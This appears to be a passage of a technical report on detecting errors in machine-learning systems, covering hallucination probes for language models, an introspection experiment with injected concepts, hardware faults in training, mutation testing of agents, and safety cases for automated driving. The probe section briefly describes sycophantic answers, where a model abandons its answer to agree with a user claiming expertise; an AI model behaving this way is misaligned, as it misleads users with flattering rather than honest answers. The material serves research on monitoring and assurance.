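|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering questions | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
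| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Summarising | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Science problems | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Writing code | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Calling software tools | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

SAPLMA led on six of the eight tasks. Hidden states did better here than on most of the image benchmarks, perhaps because a language model's output probabilities are a worse guide than MSP is for image classifiers. But SAPLMA was trained on 60% of each dataset. Averaged over all tasks on this model, the eight detectors that used hidden states scored only slightly higher (0.650) than the five based on probabilities (0.646).

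Complex detectors often perform little better than simple ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, subtracted the average hidden state of factual examples from that of hallucinated ones. A score based on this direction alone had an AUROC of 0.834, and when they removed the direction, detection fell to chance. An ordinary logistic regression on all the activations reached 0.952, matching or beating twelve more elaborate designs. They used matched pairs of factual and hallucinated text, which is an easier setting than a model's free answers, and they limit their conclusions to it.

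Probes also do better than the confidence that a model states in words. *OpenHalDet* found that stated confidence is generally a weak signal. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes improved the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) retrains a model to state the probe's score as its confidence. Neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

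### False answers from familiar associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for those consistent errors. A model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a strong association it learned between him and the city, and the same association gives the right answer when it is asked where he studied.

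To sort errors into these two kinds, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3 8B for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

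| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe appears to detect whether the model is drawing on something it learned, which often but not always coincides with truth. The same problem arises with the crouching road worker whose activations match those of a traffic cone. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting rule picks out errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But they also resembled correct answers in measurements that the rule didn't use, such as the strength of the activations for the subject's name.

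Associated errors made up 16% of the errors overall but 29% of those about the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often. A test set full of obscure names would therefore make a probe look better than it is.

A probe can also score well by recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two abilities by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a simple estimate of difficulty. They could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so they carried some information besides difficulty.

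### New tasks

Nobody can label examples of everything users will ask, so a probe for a general-purpose model has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. The linear probe's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their own method, which adds a few trainable inputs to the prompt, reached 0.52 to 0.63 on the held-out datasets. It did better on trivia questions like those it was trained on, where it raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B from 0.755 to 0.868.

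Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the weights of probes trained on seven datasets. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5. They call this nearly orthogonal, which is a loose description, because 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found lower similarities across three tasks and five models, with no pair above 0.31 and most below 0.17.

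Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the ordinary cosine between two probes is misleading. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per layer, but in their data the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions and still give almost the same scores. A cosine weighted by how much the activations vary along each direction predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer.

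Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, scientific facts and facts within a story. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that there is a general truth direction.

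The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did well, only slightly worse than the specialised probes. Probes trained on six datasets failed when tested on the seventh. Even if a general direction exists, both groups found one that worked on every task only when they had labelled examples from all of them, which doesn't help with a task nobody foresaw.

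Probes do sometimes transfer to new tasks or datasets. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, and these also detected wrong answers in mathematics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Probes for a Llama model beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on others, while probes for Gemma and Qwen fell below it on other datasets. Several of the successes involve Llama models, but Azizian and colleagues had similar failures with Llama 3.1 8B. For now, an engineer has to measure transfer separately for each model and task. The probe studies used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for the strongest models now in use.

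### Asking the model about its own state

In the methods described so far, a separate monitor reads the model's hidden states. A user could instead ask the model what is happening inside it, but a plausible reply is weak evidence, because models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their thoughts and can produce such descriptions whatever their activations are.

Anthropic's concept-injection experiment, first published in 2025, gets round this by creating an internal state that the experimenter knows. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers *v* that represents the concept. While the model answered an unrelated prompt, Lindsey added it to the activations *h*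 of one layer:

new *h* = *h* + *α* × *v*

Here *α* sets the strength. The prompt explained that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before using the injected word, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection by reading its own text.

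Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with an injection, at the layer and strength that worked best. This is its recall if we treat it as a monitor. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its false alarm rate is probably below 3% by the 3/*n* rule.

The models failed in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied detecting anything but then mentioned that the ocean was calm. Strong injections produced garbled text. Some model variants trained to avoid refusals reported injections that had not happened. No model tested before post-training (the training that turns it into an assistant) detected injections at a rate above its false alarm rate.

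Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. One was that the injection makes the model more inclined to say yes to any question, but it didn't increase the yes answers to unrelated questions. The other was that the model claims a detection only because doing so lets it mention the concept. When a new prompt let the model talk about any concept after answering "no", it still succeeded in 18% of trials.

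The experiment uses fault injection to test introspection. Engineers similarly corrupt images to test a monitor, but here the model is its own monitor. The injection provides the ground truth needed to tell whether the model's report is accurate or invented.

Other groups have reproduced the effect in open models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Vogel found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but how often the model answered "yes" rather than "no" depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection made "yes" more likely in the logits even when the model's written answer was a denial. A monitor that reads the logits could therefore detect more than one that reads only the reply.

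The main objection is that the model may be detecting only that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* cites a study in which models that passed the test couldn't reliably tell a change in their activations from a matching change in the input text. It is harder to explain how a model names the right concept if it detects only oddness, but the injection might simply make that word more likely. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism could be shallow.

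Training can greatly improve the scores. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms, using concepts that weren't in the fine-tuning data. However, injected concepts are a narrow kind of fault. A model that reports an injected "ocean" may still give a false date for a battle without reporting anything unusual, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

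### Hardware faults during training

Research on hardware faults in language models has focused particularly on training, because training runs on thousands of chips for a long time and an error can end up in the weights. Suppose 1,000 chips each calculate that a weight should change by 0.01, and the training program averages their results. If a fault makes one chip output 50, the average becomes about 0.06, six times what it should be. The program doesn't crash, and every chip continues from the wrong weight.

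*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied real machines that the managers of a large computing fleet had flagged as unhealthy. It reports that silent corruption usually comes from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. Tests on a new chip may therefore miss them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) criticizes earlier research for mostly injecting transient faults, since a permanent defect can corrupt calculations on and off for weeks.

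Few teams can deliberately train on broken hardware, so most inject faults in software. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent faults and found that a fault that starts in one place can noticeably corrupt the whole training process. The damage depended on which bit flipped and at what stage of the calculation.

*TrainSDC* (2026) measured how long the damage from faults lasts, using both the largest change in the training loss and the change that remained at the end. It tested faults in the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on earlier ones. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much each earlier token counts, did more lasting damage than faults in the values, which carry the information taken from those tokens. Faults in the values caused larger jumps in the loss, but these faded sooner, so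 an engineer who watched only for sudden jumps could miss the more harmful faults. When faults were frequent, unprotected training failed to converge, while the study's own protection method kept the results close to those of fault-free training. The two models tested, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, are very small, and larger ones might respond differently.

These four studies concern training, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how often a fault would make a finished model's answer false. To estimate that, the engineer would have to ask the model the same questions with and without faults, and someone would have to judge whether each changed answer is still true. Just counting changed answers, as researchers do with image classifiers, would overstate the harm, because one different token early in an answer can change the wording of everything after it without changing the meaning.

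### Mutating prompts and agents

Post-training mutation is still computationally feasible for a language model. Deciding when a mutant has been killed is harder, because two differently worded answers may be equally good. The earlier evidence on weight mutations comes from classifiers, so it can't show whether noise in a language model's weights resembles any fault that matters to its users.

Many developers build agents without changing the model's weights. An agent is a program in which a language model follows instructions and uses tools such as a search engine or a database. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines mutations for agents. It treats an agent as four parts (prompt, tools, model and context) and makes each mutant by changing exactly one of them. A prompt mutation might shorten the instructions or replace "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document".

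In the second of these, "condense" means almost the same as "summarize", so a good agent should behave the same way and the mutant should survive. If a test kills it, either the test or the agent may be too sensitive to wording. *AgentAssay* describes its mutation score as measuring how well the tests distinguish changes that alter the meaning from changes that don't. The score for a classifier's tests instead measures how many mutants with lower accuracy the tests detect.

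Agents also vary from run to run, so the engineer has to repeat each test, as DeepCrime repeats training. Suppose the original agent passes a test in 90% of runs and the mutant in 70%. With 20 runs of each, the original would pass 18 times and the mutant 14, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With 100 runs of each, chance would produce a gap as large as 90 against 70 less than once in a thousand times. At 100 runs per agent per test, a suite of 50 tests and 40 mutants would need about 400,000 runs if the original is rerun for each mutant, or about 200,000 if all the mutants are compared with the same runs of the original.

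Tests with a high score may still not catch the mistakes that developers actually make, such as connecting the agent to an outdated database. To check this, researchers would need a collection of real agent faults and a comparison like the one Ahmed and colleagues made for classifiers.

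## What claims in a safety case can these techniques support?

A safety case for ordinary software can use evidence from the code. Colleagues review the code, static analysis tools search it for mistakes such as division by zero without running it, and code coverage measures how much of it the tests run. In a 2020 report for the University of York, Simon Burton pointed out that these methods do not transfer easily to trained networks. A reviewer can check the program that runs a network, but the rule for recognising a pedestrian is somewhere in the weights. Code coverage is of little use because every image passes through the same multiplications, so a single test image can run nearly all of the code.

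### Counting collisions

Developers could instead drive the car and count its collisions. In the York report's example, the target is at most one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. To support that with 95% confidence, the car has to cover about 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. This is the 3/*n* bound from fault injection, since 3 × 3.85 million is 11.55 million. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day at 50 kilometres an hour would take about 290 days to cover that distance.

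A single collision raises the required distance to about 18 million kilometres. The test also fails many cars that are good enough. A car twice as safe as the target would average 1.5 collisions over 11.6 million kilometres, so it has only a 22% chance of finishing without one. Even a car ten times as safe has a 26% chance of at least one collision.

A road-test result applies only to the roads the cars drove on and the software they used. If developers retrain the network after six months, the earlier kilometres were driven with a different network, and someone has to argue that they still count as evidence. Developers therefore look for evidence that they can collect before release and again after each update.

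### A small argument for the pedestrian detector

A safety case for the braking system might start with the claim that, on dry city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, the car brakes in time for pedestrians and does not brake for traffic cones. The main evidence would come from ordinary tests, in which engineers run the network on labelled images it was not trained on and count its mistakes. Introspection, fault injection and mutation testing support narrower claims.

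| Technique | Claim it can support | Assumption | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | The monitor flags at least 90% of misclassified pedestrians | Mistakes in use resemble the labelled mistakes used to measure recall | Recall is much lower on winter images, or after retraining |
| Fault injection in the network | Fewer than 0.1% of random bit flips make the network miss a pedestrian | The injected flips represent the faults that occur in the chip | Faults in a neutron beam corrupt whole blocks of numbers and cause more misses |
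| Fault injection in the whole car | The car stops safely if the camera loses images | The scenarios include the moments when a loss is most dangerous | The same loss causes a collision while the car is overtaking |
| Mutation testing | The tests would detect a network trained without night images | A real mistake in the data would affect accuracy in a similar way | A network with a real data fault passes the same tests |

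All of these claims can be true of a dangerous car. For example, a monitor may flag 90% of a network's mistakes even though the network makes far too many. The safety case still needs a measured error rate for the network and a reason to expect a similar rate on the road.

The last column should be part of the plan from the start. If an engineer can't name a result that would make them give up a claim, the claim is probably too vague. For example, "the monitor improves safety" is too vague, but a test could refute the claim that "the monitor flags at least 90% of misclassified pedestrians."

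### The rate of unflagged errors

An error that raises an alarm need not cause harm, because the car may be able to respond. The safety argument therefore needs the rate of errors that raise no alarm. The chance that an output is wrong and unflagged is the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses it:

rate of unflagged errors = error rate × (1 − recall)

Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of pedestrians and the monitor detects those errors with a recall of 90%. The network then misclassifies 0.1% of pedestrians (0.01 × 0.10) without the monitor detecting the error.

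The recall figure is an estimate. If the monitor flagged 90 of 100 labelled mistakes, its true recall could be as low as about 84% at 95% confidence, and the rate of unflagged mistakes could be 0.16%. Reducing that rate to 0.01% would require 99% recall. To support that recall figure using the 3/*n* bound, an engineer would need about 300 labelled mistakes, and the monitor would have to flag all of them.

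The formula also ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect result. TRIM reaches 95% recall only by raising an alarm on three quarters of error-free frames. A safety case therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, and evidence that the response to an alarm works. If the car responds successfully to 80% of flagged errors, the rate of errors that can still cause harm is 0.01 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80), or 0.28%, almost three times the rate of unflagged errors.

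A more serious mistake is to combine an error rate and a recall from different conditions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Conditions | Share of pedestrians | Error rate | Recall | Unflagged errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer | 90% | 1.0% | 90% | 0.10% |
| Winter | 10% | 5.0% | 50% | 2.50% |
| Whole year | 100% | 1.4% | 76% | 0.34% |

An engineer who tested only in summer would claim an unflagged error rate of 0.10%. Measuring the error rate over the whole year but keeping the summer recall would raise the claim to 0.14%. The true rate is 0.34%, and nearly three quarters of the unflagged errors happen in winter, when the car meets only a tenth of its pedestrians. Recall can fall in this way if the monitor's signal changes meaning in a new place, as the heat maps for chest X-rays did in Hanoi.

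Adding a second monitor may help less than expected. Suppose it also has a recall of 90%. If the two monitors miss errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, and the rate of unflagged errors drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. But suppose 5% of the network's errors are like the crouching road worker, whose activations match those of a traffic cone. If both monitors rely on those activations, neither can flag these errors, so the rate is at least 0.05%, five times the estimate. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. The cause can also lie outside the network. For example, a dirty lens can hide a pedestrian from the detector and make the road look empty to the monitor.

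### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the chain of faults, errors and failures to functional insufficiencies, such as a network's weakness on images of people in winter coats. Engineers trace the weakness to its cause, in this example too few training images of people in such coats, and then check whether later parts of the system compensate for the resulting errors.

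Burton defines acceptable safety as a probability. Let *A* be the assumptions about where and how the car operates, *G* the guarantees its output must meet, and *P*(*i*) the probability of meeting input *i* in use. The condition is

(sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* and *G*) / (sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A*) ≥ *AC*

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, for example 99.9%. Nobody knows *P*(*i*) for every scene on a public road. Engineers therefore count failures in a set of tests, usually giving each test the same weight. If half of the test images in the previous example came from winter, the measured rate of unflagged errors would be 1.3%, although the rate in use is 0.34%. If all of them came from summer, it would be 0.1%. The mix of tests can change the result by a factor of 13 without any change to the car.

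Burton sorts evidence into four categories.

| Category | Example for the pedestrian detector | Where the three techniques fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Count missed pedestrians in representative tests | Mutation testing checks whether the tests would reveal a faulty network |
| Evaluation of the network's insufficiencies | Find out whether errors cluster at night or last for several frames | Injecting noise or blur into images measures robustness, and introspection can suggest why errors occur |
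| Measures during operation | Compare the camera's results with the radar's, or reject implausible outputs | Introspection provides the monitor, and fault injection tests it |
| Measures during design | Add winter images, or restrict where the car may drive | Surviving mutants and failed tests suggest what to change |

According to Burton, evidence from one category is typically not enough for a convincing argument. Road tests leave too many situations untested, a study of the network's weaknesses doesn't show how often they will matter, and a monitor's value depends on which errors the network makes. Results from one category can support the assumptions behind another. For example, if tests show that the detector rarely misses the same person in two consecutive frames, a tracker that bridges one-frame gaps becomes a credible safeguard.

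Burton measures protection during operation by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that it detects. This is recall, calculated separately for each class. A monitor that flags 99% of cones mistaken for pedestrians and 40% of pedestrians mistaken for cones could have a respectable average but miss most of the more dangerous errors. Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists comparison with other sensors as the protection against one kind of missed pedestrian, but lists no protection during operation against ordinary misclassifications. The introspection methods in this report could fill part of that gap, though the benchmarks suggest that they would often add little to MSP.

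Burton also warns that introspective measures may not directly measure the causes of failures, and treats some of them mainly as support for other evidence. Hardware faults are outside the model because functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 already cover them. A complete safety case therefore needs a separate argument about hardware faults, with its own failure rates.

The model is a framework, and Burton does not report a system that meets its criteria. The final step, inferring the failure rate on the road from test results, remains what Burton calls a "leap of faith", which good evidence can make smaller but not eliminate.

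### Can the evidence carry the claim?

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues argue in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019) that each item of evidence needs its own supporting argument. For a set of tests, that argument has to show that the tests can reveal the faults that matter, that the test images are representative, that the measured score is related to performance in use, and that the result extends to untested inputs.

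They illustrate the first requirement with pedestrians whose legs are hidden. They trained a small network on street scenes and looked for feature maps, the grids of activations in its hidden layers, that responded to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten maps they list responded to the lower body in 80–85% of cases before the masking and in 5–25% after it.

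Burton and colleagues concluded that they should reassess whether their test images could reveal faults in detecting partly hidden people. This is a sensible use of introspection before release, because engineers can use it to decide which tests to add. But the result does not show that the detector misses such people. The maps had been chosen for their response to the part that was then covered, so some drop in that response was inevitable. In the paper's example, the detector still found the woman whose legs were hidden.

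Mutation testing is most directly relevant to whether tests can reveal faults, although the realism study found that mutants only moderately resemble real faults. For fault injection, the hardest requirement is usually linking the results to performance in use, because bit flips injected in software can greatly overstate or understate the effects of faults in a chip. For a monitor, the hardest requirement is often showing that the labelled mistakes are representative.

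Burton and colleagues found that existing ways of evaluating a network offer "evidence of only limited value" for a safety case. They suggested that introspection, fault injection and mutation testing might together make a convincing argument. They did not test that suggestion, and the 2012 mutation testing study they cite concerns ordinary safety-critical software.

### Several weak items with the same flaw

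Several weak checks can together make a strong one if they are independent. For example, if an unsafe network has a 20% chance of passing each of three such checks, its chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three checks use images with the same gap, such as no winter coats, and that an unsafe network would then pass every check. Its overall chance of passing becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008, or 10.7%, which is 13 times the 0.8% chance without a shared gap. A fourth check on the same images would reduce this only to 10.1%. If using images from another source halved the chance of a shared gap, the overall chance would fall to 5.8% with no additional check.

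This objection applies to the techniques in this report because engineers often use one collection of images for all of them. They train the network on part of it, measure the monitor's recall on mistakes from another part, and inject bit flips while the network processes images from the same source. DeepCrime even discards mutants that the training images can't kill. Burton and colleagues note that test data is likely to share the biases of the training data. If the collection contains no winter coats, every result can look good because no test included them.

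Sensors can also share a flaw. In SMIRK, the network receives only the objects that the radar has already detected, so if the radar misses a pedestrian, there is no image to classify and nothing for a monitor to check. This limits the value of comparing the camera with the radar, which is one of the better ways to find a missed pedestrian.

Many items in a safety case support different claims, all of which have to be true. If the case depends on five claims and engineers are 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false is about 23% if the claims are independent, and can be as high as 25% if they are not. More evidence for the strongest claim would hardly reduce that chance.

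Diverse evidence is still useful, because the objection mostly affects favourable results. A surviving mutant reveals a gap in the tests, and a bit flip that makes the car accelerate reveals a weakness, whatever the images lack. Combining techniques is therefore a good way to look for reasons a car is unsafe, but a less reliable way to become confident that it is safe. Before engineers count two favourable results as separate support, they should list the images, labels, simulators and assumptions that both depend on.

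### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained component. SMIRK's developers followed it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS, using a network that finds stop signs as an example.

| Stage | Stop sign example |
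|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, with a false detection in fewer than 1% of frames and a position error of at most 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements for the network | Reach a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Collect images that cover each workable combination of conditions, and label partly hidden signs consistently |
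| 4. Training | Choose among candidate networks by weighing missed signs against false ones, and record the reasons |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network on difficult images that its developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, and monitor the network in use |

Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument, which engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. They can go back to an earlier stage when a result is bad. If the network fails in heavy fog, for instance, they may have to change the requirements and collect more images.

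AMLAS leaves the choice of techniques largely open. Mutation testing fits stage 5, where engineers must argue that the test data is sufficient. Fault injection can provide evidence for stage 5 by disturbing the images, or for stage 6 by disturbing the hardware. Stage 6 also covers monitoring, including how the system responds when the network no longer meets its requirements, for example by switching to another component.

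The stages require developers to keep the verification images separate from the training images. This prevents them from tuning the network to the final test, but it doesn't remove a flaw that both sets share. Paterson and colleagues also want the verification images to include a higher proportion of difficult cases than normal driving does. Such images are better at revealing weaknesses, but without reweighting, the network's error rate on them is not an estimate of its error rate on the road.

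The stop sign example shows how much the wording of a requirement matters. If engineers average over all signs, a detector can meet the 95% target even if it misses the same one sign in twenty every time. SMIRK's rule about consecutive images is better in this respect. At ten frames a second, a detector with false detections in just under 1% of frames could report a false stop sign about every ten seconds, so later software would have to filter most of them out.

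The step from metres to mAP is harder still. Paterson and colleagues propose showing that a predicted box bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But the safety argument needs the reverse, that a network violating the 1.2-metre limit also violates the mAP requirement. Otherwise the network could pass the mAP test while placing some signs too far from their true position.

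Deployment can invalidate earlier evidence. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so engineers have to repeat the verification tests on that computer. They should also remeasure the monitor's recall, because its thresholds came from the original network's activations.

Researchers have also applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, and the SMIRK safety case shows that people outside the group that developed AMLAS can use it. These uses don't show that systems built with AMLAS have fewer accidents, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method. They list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics for a network, how to justify its data, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid. The method mainly covers supervised learning in tasks such as perception, so it can't simply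 be applied to the language models in the previous section.

Clinical use of a prostate cancer system revealed a hazard that its designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor trained to detect wrong classes would not be expected to flag this error, because the class was right. The team then revised its hazard analysis, which is the kind of change AMLAS provides for after release.

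### Standards and law in late 2026

Four of the documents engineers cite most often in this field are voluntary. A manufacturer has to follow them only if a contract, regulator or law requires it, although ignoring them may be hard to defend after an accident.

| Document | What it covers | Relevance to the three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Recommends fault injection for testing protections against faults |
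| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Requires measurable acceptance criteria and validation targets, which test results and a monitor's recall can help to meet |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Covers both insufficient outputs and hardware errors, so it needs evidence about both |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Leaves developers to argue that their choice of tests and monitoring is adequate |

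ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the newest of the four. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. None of the four sets a mutation score or AUROC that counts as proof of safety. An engineer who follows ISO 21448 still has to explain why a recall of 90%, for example, is enough for the hazard in question.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but how it applies depends on the product. Its requirements for high-risk systems include testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and resilience to errors and faults, but they don't mention fault injection or mutation testing. These requirements apply directly to medical devices that the Act classes as high-risk, such as a chest X-ray classifier. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they take effect for such devices on 2 August 2028, later than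 originally planned.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, introduced the delay, partly on the grounds that technical standards were late. The amendments also narrow the term "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A trained monitor meant to catch dangerous mistakes could therefore count as a safety component itself, while a feature meant only for convenience would not.

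The Act's requirements on testing and resilience apply to cars only indirectly. An annex to the Act places the European Union's general safety regulation for vehicles in the group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the amended text keeps it there. Those few articles do not include the requirements on testing and resilience. Under the vehicle regulation, the European Commission must instead take these requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components, according to the European Union's consolidated text of August 2026. The Commission therefore has room to decide how a requirement for resilience becomes a test for a car.

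Fully automated vehicles also need type-approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. Under rules that the European Union amended in March 2026, approval authorities or their technical services assess the automated driving system against binding technical specifications. A manufacturer can use a safety case built with AMLAS or UL 4600 to organise its evidence, but the system must still meet those specifications.
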